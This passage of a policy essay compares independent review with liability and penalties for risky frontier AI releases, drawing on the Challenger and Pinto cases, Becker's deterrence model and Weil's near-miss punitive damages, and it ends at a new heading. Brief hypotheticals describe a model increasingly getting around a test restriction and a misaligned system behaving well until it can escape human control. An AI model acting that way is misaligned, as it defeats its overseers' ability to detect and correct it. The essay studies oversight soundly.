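# Independent outside review versus liability and deterrence as remedies for risky AI releases

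## Normalized risk and calculated rule-breaking as explanations of a risky release

Outside review and deterrence are two ways of keeping a company from releasing a dangerous product. In outside review, people who neither work for the company nor answer to its managers examine its systems and decisions. Deterrence gives managers a reason to choose the safer course because they foresee a fine, a lawsuit or a prosecution. Both are possible remedies when a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, releases a system that later looks too risky.

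Which remedy helps depends largely on why the company took the risk. In calculated rule-breaking, people at the company know that they are breaking a rule or that others could come to harm, and they go ahead because the gain looks larger than the penalty. In normalized risk, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, they have lived with warning signs for so long that they no longer treat them as warnings, and so they see no rule or standard being broken. The threat of punishment can affect a company's decision if it is weighing the penalty against the gain, but people who believe that a release is safe and lawful have no reason to consider the penalty.

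Both ideas come from the study of corporate crime and of accidents, where they predate the AI industry and are still in use. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026) lists the deterrent effect of sanctions and the normalization of deviance among the interests criminologists share with scholars of regulation.

### Three images of the firm that breaks the law

The American political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz gave the calculating company its usual name, the "amoral calculator", in 1984, when they described three images of businesses that violate regulations. They had talked to inspectors and enforcement officials, and to managers at the foundries, refineries, nursing homes and dairies those officials regulated.

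An amoral calculator breaks the law whenever the profit from doing so exceeds the penalty, discounted by the chance of escaping it. The regulator should treat such a firm as a policeman would, inspecting often and punishing hard. A principled dissenter mostly obeys the law but balks at a rule its managers think unreasonable. Here the regulator does better as a politician, who hears the complaint, bargains, and bends the rule where the firm has a point. An incompetent firm means to comply but fails because its managers do not know the rule or do not supervise the people who must carry it out. It needs the regulator to act as a consultant and teach it how to comply. Kagan and Scholz warned that a regulator who assumes every violation has the same cause will do damage wherever the cause was different.

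None of the three kinds of firm quite fits a company whose people have come to see a risk as normal. The incompetent firm is the closest, but the engineers in the best-known case of normalized risk knew their rules and were careful about them.

Of the three, the calculator has had by far the most influence on law. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) calls it the most widely accepted model of corporate crime but finds that researchers have mostly assumed it is true. Many statistical studies have found that organizations under competitive or financial strain break more laws, but their data are counts of organizations, not observations of people making choices. Two case histories did much to persuade people of the model. One was an American price-fixing conspiracy among makers of electrical equipment. The other was the Ford Pinto, which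 Ford kept producing after officials had weighed the cost of a safer design against the money value of the lives it would save. Vaughan contrasts these cases with a review by the criminologist Peter Grabosky of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, in which he found careful weighing of costs and benefits in two. Public bodies don't depend on profit, so his count is weak evidence of how often companies calculate, but it does suggest that calculation has to be shown in each case.

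### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger lifted off on 28 January 1986 and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Its solid rocket boosters were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. That morning the rings failed and hot gas burned through. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

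A presidential commission investigated, and its findings seemed to show amoral calculation. NASA depended on a high flight rate for its income. Its managers had allowed flights with damaged O-rings for years. They went ahead with this launch despite the engineers' objections and did not tell their superiors about the dispute.

Vaughan believed this too at first. As she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she wanted an example of misconduct by an organization that did not seek profit, and she used rule violations as her test. She picked the three most controversial violations from the commission's report and checked them against NASA's own procedures. In the thirteenth month, she found that all three actions had complied with the rules. She abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, drawing on material that included more than 122,000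 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

Insiders and outsiders understood one of the apparent violations very differently. In 1985, after heavy O-ring damage on one mission, NASA managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the booster project manager waived it before each remaining flight that year. Commission members were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a launch constraint ensured that a part got an extra review before flight, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place and that an exception was allowed.

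Outsiders misread the language of risk in the same way. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters, and compared the decision-making to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other shuttle parts. Before the first flight, NASA had made it a rule that engineers must assess every remaining risk and find it acceptable before any launch. Inside the program, "catastrophe" was a category in a system for ranking parts by the consequences of failure, and more than 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters. A 1985 memo in which the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" therefore reads as more of an alarm today than it did then. Managers and engineers who wanted to convey real worry to each other spoke of having "a bad day".

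So the people involved had followed their rules, and the rules had not kept the crew safe. Vaughan explains this by how the engineers handled each anomaly, meaning a result that departed from the design's predictions. They had predicted no damage to the booster joints. When a booster came back with an eroded O-ring, the group responsible for the joints first treated the erosion as a raised risk. It then ran tests and calculations, found a cause that seemed peculiar to that flight, made a repair, and concluded that the joint could tolerate that much erosion. It therefore classed the risk as acceptable and recommended flying. Usually the next flights returned undamaged, which seemed to confirm the analysis. The first such decision also set a numerical standard against which the group measured later damage. The group repeated this sequence launch after launch, and the amount of erosion it would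 accept grew.

The pattern of damage made this easy. Most launches had none, and the incidents that did occur were separate, each with its own explanation. Vaughan thinks that if erosion had appeared on every flight, or all at once, or with one visible cause, the group might have had a signal strong enough to upset its belief.

She names three causes and holds that none would have been enough alone. The first is the work group's shared belief, which managers and engineers formed together. They were used to expecting damage, because nobody had flown such a design before and a reusable shuttle would need some repair after each mission.

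The belief lasted because of the culture of production, Vaughan's term for the ideas about normal work that people brought with them from their profession and from NASA's circumstances. Engineers learn in training to expect tight budgets and to trade cost against safety. After the Apollo program, NASA had won the shuttle's funding by promising Congress a vehicle that would largely pay for itself, so schedule and cost now mattered alongside the rigorous measurement it had long insisted on. Heavy use of contractors had also added many procedures. Each of these demands helped keep the boosters flying. The group had numbers to show that the joints held, though it did not fully understand why. Concern for the schedule discouraged the long halt needed for further tests, and following procedure reassured everyone that the answer was right. One booster manager told Vaughan, "On the joints, we were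 just eroding O-rings." He said he used to spend far more of his day on faulty parachutes, because a booster sank if its parachutes failed, and that was expensive.

Structural secrecy, the third cause, explains why nobody else stepped in. Division of labour, hierarchy and specialised knowledge hide problems from other people in an organization without anyone intending it. Everyone at NASA who needed to know about the O-ring damage knew, but they had only the work group's own view of how serious it was. NASA's review panels missed the fault for the same reason.

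All of this was in place on the evening of 27 January, when 34 people at three sites held a telephone conference about the cold. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, which the company had never done before, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance. Their hastily prepared charts contained errors and included some of the data they had used to justify earlier flights. Gas had also leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F, which weakened the argument about cold. NASA's managers attacked the analysis harshly. Thiokol asked for a break, and while its line was muted its senior managers reversed the recommendation, one of them after a colleague told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management one. The people at the other two sites never learned that the engineers in Utah still objected, and the engineers did not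 know that people at those sites had been expecting a cancellation.

In Vaughan's reconstruction, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the conference expecting further damage to the boosters but no disaster. After the accident, two investigators, neither of them an engineer, plotted temperature against O-ring damage for every launch and found a clear correlation. The data had been available on the night of the conference, but nobody had thought to plot them.

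### The objection that managers used their power

The sociologist Charles Perrow is known for the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some technologies are so complex and tightly connected that accidents in them are inevitable. Allinson (1998) notes in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that Perrow did not consider Challenger a normal accident. Perrow argued that managers who wanted to launch used their power to override engineers who did not, and that cultural explanations obscure this. Silbey (2009) similarly criticizes the popularity of "safety culture" as an explanation of disasters. In a passage that Dekker and Nyce (2013) quote in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, she argues that talk of culture obscures the different interests and power relations inside an organization, and often leaves low-level workers responsible.

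People who took part in the launch debate have objected too. Boisjoly, who had fought hardest against the launch, read Vaughan's manuscript and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, also opposed the launch. According to Aerossurance, his later book reports that some NASA and Thiokol personnel were untruthful after the disaster. Others have suspected that Thiokol's executives were thinking of their bid for a new booster contract.

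Allinson, a philosopher of management ethics, makes the harshest case. He thinks "mistake" is the wrong word for a chain of choices that put safety below other things. NASA had picked Thiokol's booster although its design ranked last of the four submitted on engineering. Nobody told the crew about the O-rings. Senior managers testified that they would have stopped the launch had they known of the engineers' resistance, so Allinson rejects the defence that middle managers were not obliged to tell them. Against Vaughan's account, he also quotes her own finding that top officials "purposefully weakened" the internal safety system.

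Vaughan argues convincingly that managers had not spent the years before the Challenger launch overruling worried engineers. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves prepared the charts that justified the earlier flights, and they had once started a two-month launch delay, so they were able to stop a flight. The picture of good engineers and bad managers came partly from the commission's choice of witnesses. Of the 15 working engineers on the conference call, it heard only the seven who had opposed the launch.

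Vaughan's evidence is weaker for the night before the launch. Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' advice in private, under pressure from an important customer, and that was an exercise of power whatever they sincerely believed about the O-rings. Her test, which checks conduct against the rulebook, also misses anyone who keeps every rule while knowingly exposing other people to danger. She found no sign of intent to do harm, but she relied largely on documents that officials had written for official purposes and on what they said after seven people had died.

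The two accounts are closer than the dispute between them suggests. Even Vaughan says that powerful people in Congress, the White House and NASA's top offices created the conditions for the tragedy by bargaining over budgets and flight rates. They fixed the schedule and the resources, and the people below them came to see the resulting risks as ordinary. Normalized risk better explains why the boosters were still flying in January 1986, but Perrow's account is at least as good at explaining what happened while the teleconference line was muted.

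### From diagnosis to remedy

Vaughan concludes from the case that control should target the cause. If a regulator fines a company or a court jails a manager but nothing else changes, the next person in the job faces the same goals, gaps in information and idea of what is normal. In 2003, for example, NASA's shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Vaughan reports that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly classed it as an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis. A few days after the accident, the program manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan thinks a predecessor might have said the same about O-ring erosion before 1986. Yet few of the top managers who had lived through Challenger were still in their posts by 1996, seven years before Columbia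 broke up.

The table sets the three images of Kagan and Scholz beside Vaughan's three causes of normalized risk, with the remedy that each diagnosis suggests.

| Diagnosis | How the people deciding see it | Remedy aimed at that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated rule-breaking | The gain is worth the likely penalty | Penalties, liability, enforceable rules |
| Principled dissent | The rule is unreasonable | Negotiation, and a better rule |
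| Incompetence | They meant to comply | Advice and education |
| Normalized risk: shared belief | The warning sign is acceptable | Frequent visits by outsiders with fresh eyes |
| Normalized risk: culture of production | Trading safety against schedule is ordinary work | A duty on top managers to match goals to resources |
| Normalized risk: structural secrecy | Those outside the work group rely on its account | New reporting lines, inspectors inside the firm, protection for whistleblowers |

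The remedies for normalized risk come from Vaughan, who borrowed several of them from the legal scholar Christopher Stone. She offers them as examples for debate and has not tested them. She thinks punishment is appropriate for holding people accountable and making them repay what they have cost others. She doubts only that it prevents much when people see nothing wrong in what they do.

Scholz changed his view in a similar way after working on the calculator. In *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (1997), he writes that he had once expected the simple deterrence model to explain most of how companies respond to regulators, but came to think it explains a small, though important, part. The model assumes that companies know everything relevant, that the law defines misconduct clearly, that legal penalties are companies' main reason to obey, and that enforcers use their resources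 as well as they can. But busy managers often don't know everything relevant, and while they deal with the trouble in front of them, danger elsewhere grows beyond what they themselves would want. Scholz recommends more monitors for such errors, whether the company's own, its insurers' or the state's, because each may catch what the others overlook.

### Offenders who know the law and think little of it

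In practice the diagnoses mix, although a table of separate rows makes them look exclusive. The electrical-equipment conspiracy is the clearest example. The criminologist Gilbert Geis, who published the classic study of it in 1967, quoted executives who said they had known at the time that price-fixing was illegal and harmful. For years scholars cited them as model amoral calculators. But Geis also found that they were following the norms of their industry. Vaughan reads his evidence as showing that they didn't see their conduct as deviant, even though they knew it was a crime.

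Because of that combination, the diagnosis does not settle which remedy would work. The price-fixers knew they were breaking the law, so the threat of prison could have deterred them. But a person who regards an offence as a normal part of business may never compare the gain with the penalty, and so may not notice that the penalty has gone up.

The Pinto may be another mixed case. In an internal document, Ford valued a human life at $200,000 and calculated that redesigning the car would cost far more than the accidents. But Frank Cullen, who wrote the main study of the case, suggested to Vaughan, only as a possibility, that the officials were conforming to the norms of their company and of a competitive industry, and thought of the decision as good business. Vaughan suspects that many apparent calculators never saw their conduct as wrong, but her evidence comes mainly from rereading studies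 that other researchers designed for other purposes.

### The same two explanations in an AI company

A frontier developer's release decision involves a safety framework, pre-release testing and a system card. The safety framework is a policy in which the company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. In pre-release testing, the company's staff, and sometimes outsiders, measure those capabilities and look for unsafe behaviour before customers get the model. The company publishes the system card with the model to describe the test results and the safeguards.

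Suppose that testers find that a new model exceeds one of the framework's thresholds, and the required safeguards will take two more months. A rival is about to release. The managers know they have committed to the safeguards, but they expect that no regulator will act and that any damages will come late and be smaller than the revenue they would lose by waiting, so they release the model. They also have a motive to describe the test result vaguely in the system card. This is calculated rule-breaking, and the company's messages probably contain a record of one person pointing out the commitment and another deciding to disregard it.

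Suppose instead that testers catch a model getting around a restriction in a test environment. They take it seriously, trace it to a quirk of the test, fix the quirk and approve the release, and nothing bad follows. The next model does the same thing somewhat more often, but the increase looks small compared with the earlier figure. Several models later, the company publishes a rate that would have stopped the first release, and the system card describes it as similar to that of previous models. Everyone involved has followed the framework and could explain each decision.

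The conditions that led NASA to keep flying Challenger's boosters probably have counterparts at AI companies. Competition and announced launch dates can make a short testing period seem normal. The testers know how ambiguous a result was, but the executives who approve the release read a summary, and the public reads a shorter one. Safety frameworks also sort dangers into named levels, and people who use words like "critical" every week may become as used to them as NASA's engineers were to "catastrophe".

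An AI company is harder to diagnose than NASA was, for two reasons. A company that writes its own safety framework can revise it shortly before a release, and an investigator then learns even less from the fact that nobody broke a rule. A company may also never hear of the harm people do with a model it has released, whereas NASA recovered its boosters after a flight and could measure the erosion of their O-rings. A few months without reported harm are therefore weaker evidence of safety than an undamaged O-ring was.

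A risky release could also involve both normalized risk and calculated rule-breaking. Staff who know they are falling short of a published commitment, and who believe every competitor does the same, are in much the same position as the electrical-equipment executives. To judge which explanation fits them better, an investigator would need what they wrote before the release, such as test logs, drafts of the system card and messages about the launch date. Those records would be a better guide than the staff's recollections after an accident or an outsider's reading of a word like "waiver".

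## How liability and penalties change a calculating company's decision

The standard theory of how penalties influence a calculating offender comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders differ from other people in the costs and benefits they face, not in their motives.

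For a company that cares only about money, this turns the amoral calculator's rule into a formula. The company goes ahead if

*gain > chance of a sanction × size of the sanction*

Suppose a regulator catches one violation in ten and fines the offender $1 million. A company then expects each violation to cost it $100,000, so it will commit one that brings in $150,000 and refrain from one that brings in $80,000. Doubling either the fine or the chance of a fine doubles this expected cost, and the bigger fine is usually cheaper for the state because it needs no extra inspectors. But Becker notes that people with judicial experience generally think offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity.

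Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, given what police and courts cost. For AI, the corresponding aim is for a developer to weigh harm to other people as if it were its own loss. The developer would then still release a model if the benefits outweighed the risk, and otherwise hold it back.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Besides regulators' fines, a company may have to pay damages to people it has harmed. Tort law, which governs such claims, has two main rules for deciding when a company must pay.

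Under negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care. Economists usually define too little care as leaving out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Someone harmed by an AI system would have to show which test or safeguard the developer should have added, which is hard when the industry has no settled standard and the developer holds most of the evidence.

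Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The victim must still prove that the company's activity caused the harm, but the court does not have to decide how much care was enough. American courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. He thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same category.

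Ordinary damages cover the victim's loss. Punitive damages are added to punish the company and deter others. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of "oppression, fraud or malice", according to Advocate's *Punitive damages*, an article for trial lawyers. Its courts count conscious disregard for other people's safety as malice, which fairly describes calculated rule-breaking. Economists also see punitive damages as a way to make up for the cases in which companies escape liability. If companies that cause harm escape it half the time, a court can double the damages whenever it holds one liable.

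### When liability works better than regulation

A legislature can also set safety rules in advance and punish companies that break them, even if no one is harmed. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1984) identifies four conditions that affect the choice between such rules and liability.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company knows more than the authorities about the risk and the cost of reducing it, and a drawback if it knows less. Liability deters a company less if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay for all the harm it might do, because damages beyond its means do not affect its decision. Liability also deters less when victims might not sue, since they may not know what harmed them, or each may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Administrative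 cost tends to favour liability, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies too.

For frontier AI, these conditions conflict. A developer knows its models and test results better than any official, which favours liability. But the worst harms could exceed any company's assets and might be hard to trace, which favours regulation. Shavell concludes that serious health and environmental hazards call for direct regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he shows that either method can be better than the other, and that using both is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they know too little about the risk, and liability is too weak when companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

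### A release worth $400 million

An invented example shows how much a company's inability to pay can matter. The company would gain $400 million by releasing a model early, but the early release adds a 1% chance that the model will do $100 billion of harm. If it does, courts will hold the company liable half the time, and the company can pay at most $20 billion.

The expected loss to society is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is more than the release is worth. The company expects to pay 1% × 50% × $20 billion, or $100 million. Its expected gain from the release is still $300 million, so it releases the model.

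In Becker's comparison, the sanction is therefore the smaller of the damages and the company's assets. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time, except in the last row, which changes two.

| Change | What the company expects to pay | Does it release? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | Yes |
| Damages double to $200 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| Liability becomes certain | $200 million | Yes |
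| The company can pay $100 billion | $500 million | No |
| Liability is certain and the company can pay $100 billion | $1 billion | No |

Doubling the damages, the standard remedy when a company escapes liability half the time, would add no deterrence here because the company could pay only a fifth of the original damages. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. If that guaranteed a judgment every time, the deterrent would be stronger, but this company would still go ahead with the release. With even odds of liability, it would hold back only if more than $80 billion were at stake, whether the money was its own or an insurer's.

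The calculation includes only the dollar value of the $20 billion loss. Managers might fear bankruptcy more than that value implies and be more cautious, while managers of a company already close to failure would have less to lose and might gamble. Prison sentences for individuals wouldn't depend on what the company can pay, but a prosecutor would have to prove who knew what.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

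In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He calls these risks uninsurable. Since no court could make developers pay after such a catastrophe, he would make them pay after a near miss, an event that did little harm but whose cause could have done a great deal. The near miss must still have hurt somebody, because otherwise nobody could sue.

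In his Noema article, Weil imagines a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) that reveals its misalignment while the harm is still small. The company can then reprogram it or shut it down. A system that understood its situation better might behave well until it could escape human control. By deploying the system, the developer risked both outcomes. Ordinary damages would make the developer pay only for the small harm that occurred, so Weil would add punitive damages for the risk that the system would escape control.

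Suppose the early release also adds a 5% chance of a near miss, and a near miss always leads to liability. Society expects to lose $1 billion from the catastrophe and the company expects to pay $100 million, a gap of $900 million. To close the gap, the punitive award for a near miss must be $900 million divided by 5%, or $18 billion. The company then expects to pay $100 million for the catastrophe and $900 million for near misses. That $1 billion total exceeds the $400 million it would gain from releasing early, so it waits.

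This result depends on several assumptions. The near miss and the catastrophe cannot both happen, so the company never owes for both. The court knows how likely the catastrophe was and how much harm it would have done. The company has $20 billion when the judgment comes and cares only about the average outcome. Ordinary compensation for the near miss is small enough to ignore.

A punitive award much smaller than $18 billion would stop this particular release. The company is $300 million ahead without the award, so anything above $6 billion would be enough. An $18 billion award makes the company bear the whole expected harm, so it would also stop a release with the same risks and a gain of, say, $900 million. But the company's assets again limit deterrence if near misses are rare. If the chance of one were below 1.5%, no award the company could pay would change its decision.

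### Difficulties with the proposal

Victims must prove that an AI system caused their injury. Even a developer often cannot explain why its system produced a particular output, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The system may also have changed since its release, and several companies may have helped build and deploy it. If victims of a near miss could prove their case only half the time, the award in the example would have to rise to $36 billion for the company to face the full expected harm, which is more than the company has. An award of $20 billion would still stop the release, but the company would face only part of the expected harm.

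Delay weakens deterrence too. Ford's board approved the Pinto in January 1969, and a California appeals court upheld the verdict in the best-known lawsuit over the car in May 1981. A company that discounts future payments by 10% a year values $1 billion due in ten years at about $386 million. That is just under the gain from early release in the example, so the company would go ahead unless the court added interest. Weil describes the damages he proposes as a way to pull expected liability forward. A lawsuit over a near miss could begin before a catastrophe happens, but it could still take years.

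Existing law is an obstacle to an $18 billion award. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says American law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He wants to change both. A legislature could drop the malice requirement for punitive damages, but it could not remove the limits that courts have derived from the Constitution. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If a near miss did $50 million of harm, an $18 billion award would be 360 times the compensatory damages.

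Courts have cut awards far smaller than that. After a 1999 verdict of $4.9 billion against General Motors over a fuel-tank fire, the punitive part was reduced to about $1 billion. In another case, Ford had concealed a used car's repair history, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages to buyers whose compensation was $17,811.60. According to the California Supreme Court, the appeals court held that the Constitution allowed punishment only for the fraud on those buyers, not for Ford's overall conduct. The California Supreme Court gave more weight to the wider practice but did not restore the $10 million. Weil's awards would raise a harder version of the same question, because they would depend mostly on harm that had not happened to anyone.

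Weil concedes that some catastrophes might come without warning. He writes that the damages he proposes can deter only those large incidents that are connected with smaller, more likely ones, and that he doesn't know of a politically viable policy that would do much about the rest. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he concedes that liability also has trouble with races between companies. One company's progress may push its rivals to hurry and take less care, and he thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to hold the first company liable for what the others then do.

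A company might also suppress near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the company in the example adds a filter that cuts the chance of a near miss from 5% to 1% but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. It now expects to pay $180 million for near misses and $100 million for the catastrophe, and releasing early is profitable again. Weil agrees that this could happen. He proposes tying the size of the award to how much the catastrophic risk falls when a company takes steps to prevent the smaller harm. The award would then be small if a filter could have stopped the near miss and large if only a safer model could have prevented it.

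That is sound in principle, but a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened and how much particular safeguards would change it. If a court mistakenly put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, it would award $1.8 billion, and the company would expect a net gain. A regulator who set safety rules in advance would need similar estimates, so this difficulty is not an argument for relying on regulation alone. But liability depends more on expert witnesses than its supporters tend to suggest.

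AI policy writers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mainly fill gaps until legislatures set up proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. According to a Harvard College (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, his framework by February 2026 combined punitive damages, strict liability, and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance matters to the argument because it is the only one of the three that raises the amount a developer can pay.

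### What fines did to water pollution

Evidence can partly show whether companies respond to penalties as Becker's theory predicts. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill's permit limited its discharges of two common pollutants, and the mill had to report its discharges every month. Shimshack and Ward matched these reports to the inspections, warnings and fines that 23 state and federal authorities recorded.

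In an average month, a little over 2% of mills broke their limits, and 99 of the 217 did so at least once in the nine years. Authorities penalized few of the violations they detected. When they imposed a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds over the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the one fined. Shimshack and Ward conclude that a fine works mainly by showing other mills that the regulator is willing to impose one. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection had much less effect than an additional fine.

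Mills might have responded to a fine by hiding violations instead of preventing them. Shimshack and Ward looked for signs of this by comparing reports made while an inspector was present with those made at other times, and found no significant difference. The test is imperfect, because a mill could clean up for an inspector's visit. But employees can go to prison for lying in these reports, so they had good reason to tell the truth.

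The study is good evidence that fines deter companies that know the rule and choose how closely to follow it. Shimshack and Ward say that truly accidental violations of these limits are unusual. The setting also suited deterrence especially well. The law set a numerical limit, the mills checked their compliance each month, and a fine could follow soon enough for a plant manager to care. None of these conditions holds for a rare disaster caused by an AI system. A duty to publish test results or report incidents is more like the mills' permits, because a regulator could check compliance regularly and fine a company before anyone was harmed.

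Stronger enforcement can also move an activity elsewhere. Shimshack and Ward cite earlier studies which found that American steel mills were more likely to close if they expected heavy regulatory action, and that companies put a smaller share of their production in stricter states. A frontier developer serves customers in many countries and may be able to move more easily than a paper mill.

### The Ford Pinto

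The Ford Pinto case is less straightforward than most people remember it, as a company pricing its customers' lives. Ford began producing the car in 1970, with a fuel tank behind the rear axle that could rupture in a rear-end collision. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that engineers had found this in crash tests before production, and that senior officials went ahead because the factory machinery was already tooled. The magazine also publicized a Ford memo that valued a life at $200,000. The memo put the cost of preventing leaks at $11 a vehicle, or $137 million in all, and the benefit at $49.5 million. Readers took this as the calculation Ford had used to decide that settling with victims was cheaper than fixing the car.

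The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford staff wrote the memo in 1973, about three years after the first Pintos left the factory. They wrote it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule. The memo dealt with rollover fires, not rear-end collisions, and its figures covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from every manufacturer. The $200,000 value came from the agency and represented society's loss from a death, not what Ford expected to pay in court. The memo is therefore not evidence that Ford compared profits with lawsuits when it designed the Pinto.

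Schwartz found from the trial record that a stronger bumper, some reinforcement and a smoother axle housing would have cost about $9 a car and made it appreciably safer. He thought it plausible that Ford rejected these changes because of their cost, knowing that more customers might die. A document from April 1971 is closer to the legendary calculation. In it, Ford's engineers recommended saving $20.9 million across the company's range by waiting until 1976 to add fuel-tank protection that would cost $4 to $8 a car. The California Court of Appeal held in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) that a jury could infer from this document that managers had put off safety improvements to increase profits. Schwartz warned against treating the court's opinion as a neutral history, because judges on appeal had to read the evidence in favour of the side that had won at trial.

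The Pinto was not unusually deadly overall. *Pinto Madness* estimated that its fires had killed 500 to 900 people, while the federal agency counted 27 deaths in rear-end crashes with fire between 1970 and mid-1977. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites figures from Schwartz's article of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos each year, compared with 7.3 per million for small cars in general. The Pinto did worse than other small cars in rear-end crashes with fire, by about a fifth in one set of figures.

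The case is discouraging as a test of deterrence. In February 1978, a jury awarded Richard Grimshaw, who had been severely burned at 13, about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. The reduced award equaled a little more than one day of Ford's after-tax income for 1976, and about a sixth of what the engineers had hoped to save by waiting. Ford also faced more than a hundred other suits over rear-end accidents. Indiana prosecuted the company for reckless homicide after another crash killed three teenagers, but the maximum fine was $30,000 and the jury acquitted.

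Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in June 1978, four months after the Grimshaw verdict. The verdict was at most one of several causes, because by then Ford also faced heavy press coverage and the federal agency had found the fuel system defective. An executive weighing the legal risk in 1970 would have had little reason to expect any of these events.

Companies may also have learned from the case to avoid putting such calculations on paper. Two weeks before the verdict, California's Supreme Court had issued an opinion that encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's benefits against its dangers. Schwartz thought many companies were reluctant to do so because juries find the practice repugnant. Under strict liability, an AI developer would have good reason to estimate the harm a release might do, but the estimate could later be used as evidence of conscious disregard.

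Not everyone at Ford was weighing costs against benefits. The company's recall staff twice considered reports of burned Pintos and voted against a recall. At the first meeting, they didn't know about the crash tests or any cost-benefit analysis. By the second, they had seen the test results but still thought it normal for a small car to crumple when hit from behind.

### Lawsuits over harm from AI

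Most of the prominent American lawsuits over injuries from AI systems concern chatbots and young people. In the leading ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead that a mother had brought after her son's suicide, according to UIC Law Library. The court was willing to treat the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expression. The ruling matters because product liability, which includes some strict liability, has traditionally applied to physical goods and not to services. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

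In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old also sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their son's suicide. The next month, families filed three suits against Character Technologies in Colorado and New York over the death or injury of children aged 13 and 14. In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle the Garcia case and several others. The court in Garcia had ruled only that the claim could proceed, so the settlement left open whether the chatbot had caused the death in that case.

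By Shavell's conditions, liability should work comparatively well in these cases, because each has a known victim, a defendant that can probably afford the damages, and a record of the conversations. The cases give developers a reason to protect young users, but they would do less to deter the release in the $400 million example. Weil's punitive damages would apply only if the precautions that might have saved these children also made a catastrophe less likely, and many of those precautions, such as age checks, have little connection to catastrophic risk.

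Settlements may also deter other companies less than the paper mills' fines did. Those fines worked largely because neighbouring mills could see what the regulator had done. A developer that reads about a confidential settlement learns that a rival has paid, but not how much or for which design decision.

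## Why deterrence does little when the risk looks normal

A company that weighs its gain against the expected penalty, as in Becker's formula, has to estimate that penalty from what its people believe about the product's danger and what the law requires. Vaughan doubts that deterrence can do much about a normalized risk, because those beliefs are already wrong before the company weighs gain against penalty. People who think a warning sign is acceptable expect only benefits from going ahead.

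In a large organization, there may not even be one person whom the threat of punishment could deter. Vaughan points out that each employee in a chain may act legitimately while their combined actions break the law, and some of them may not know it. At an AI company, one team might shorten a slow test, another might summarize the results, and an executive might approve the release after reading the summary, all without thinking that a law against reckless releases applied to them.

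### The $400 million release with a wrong estimate

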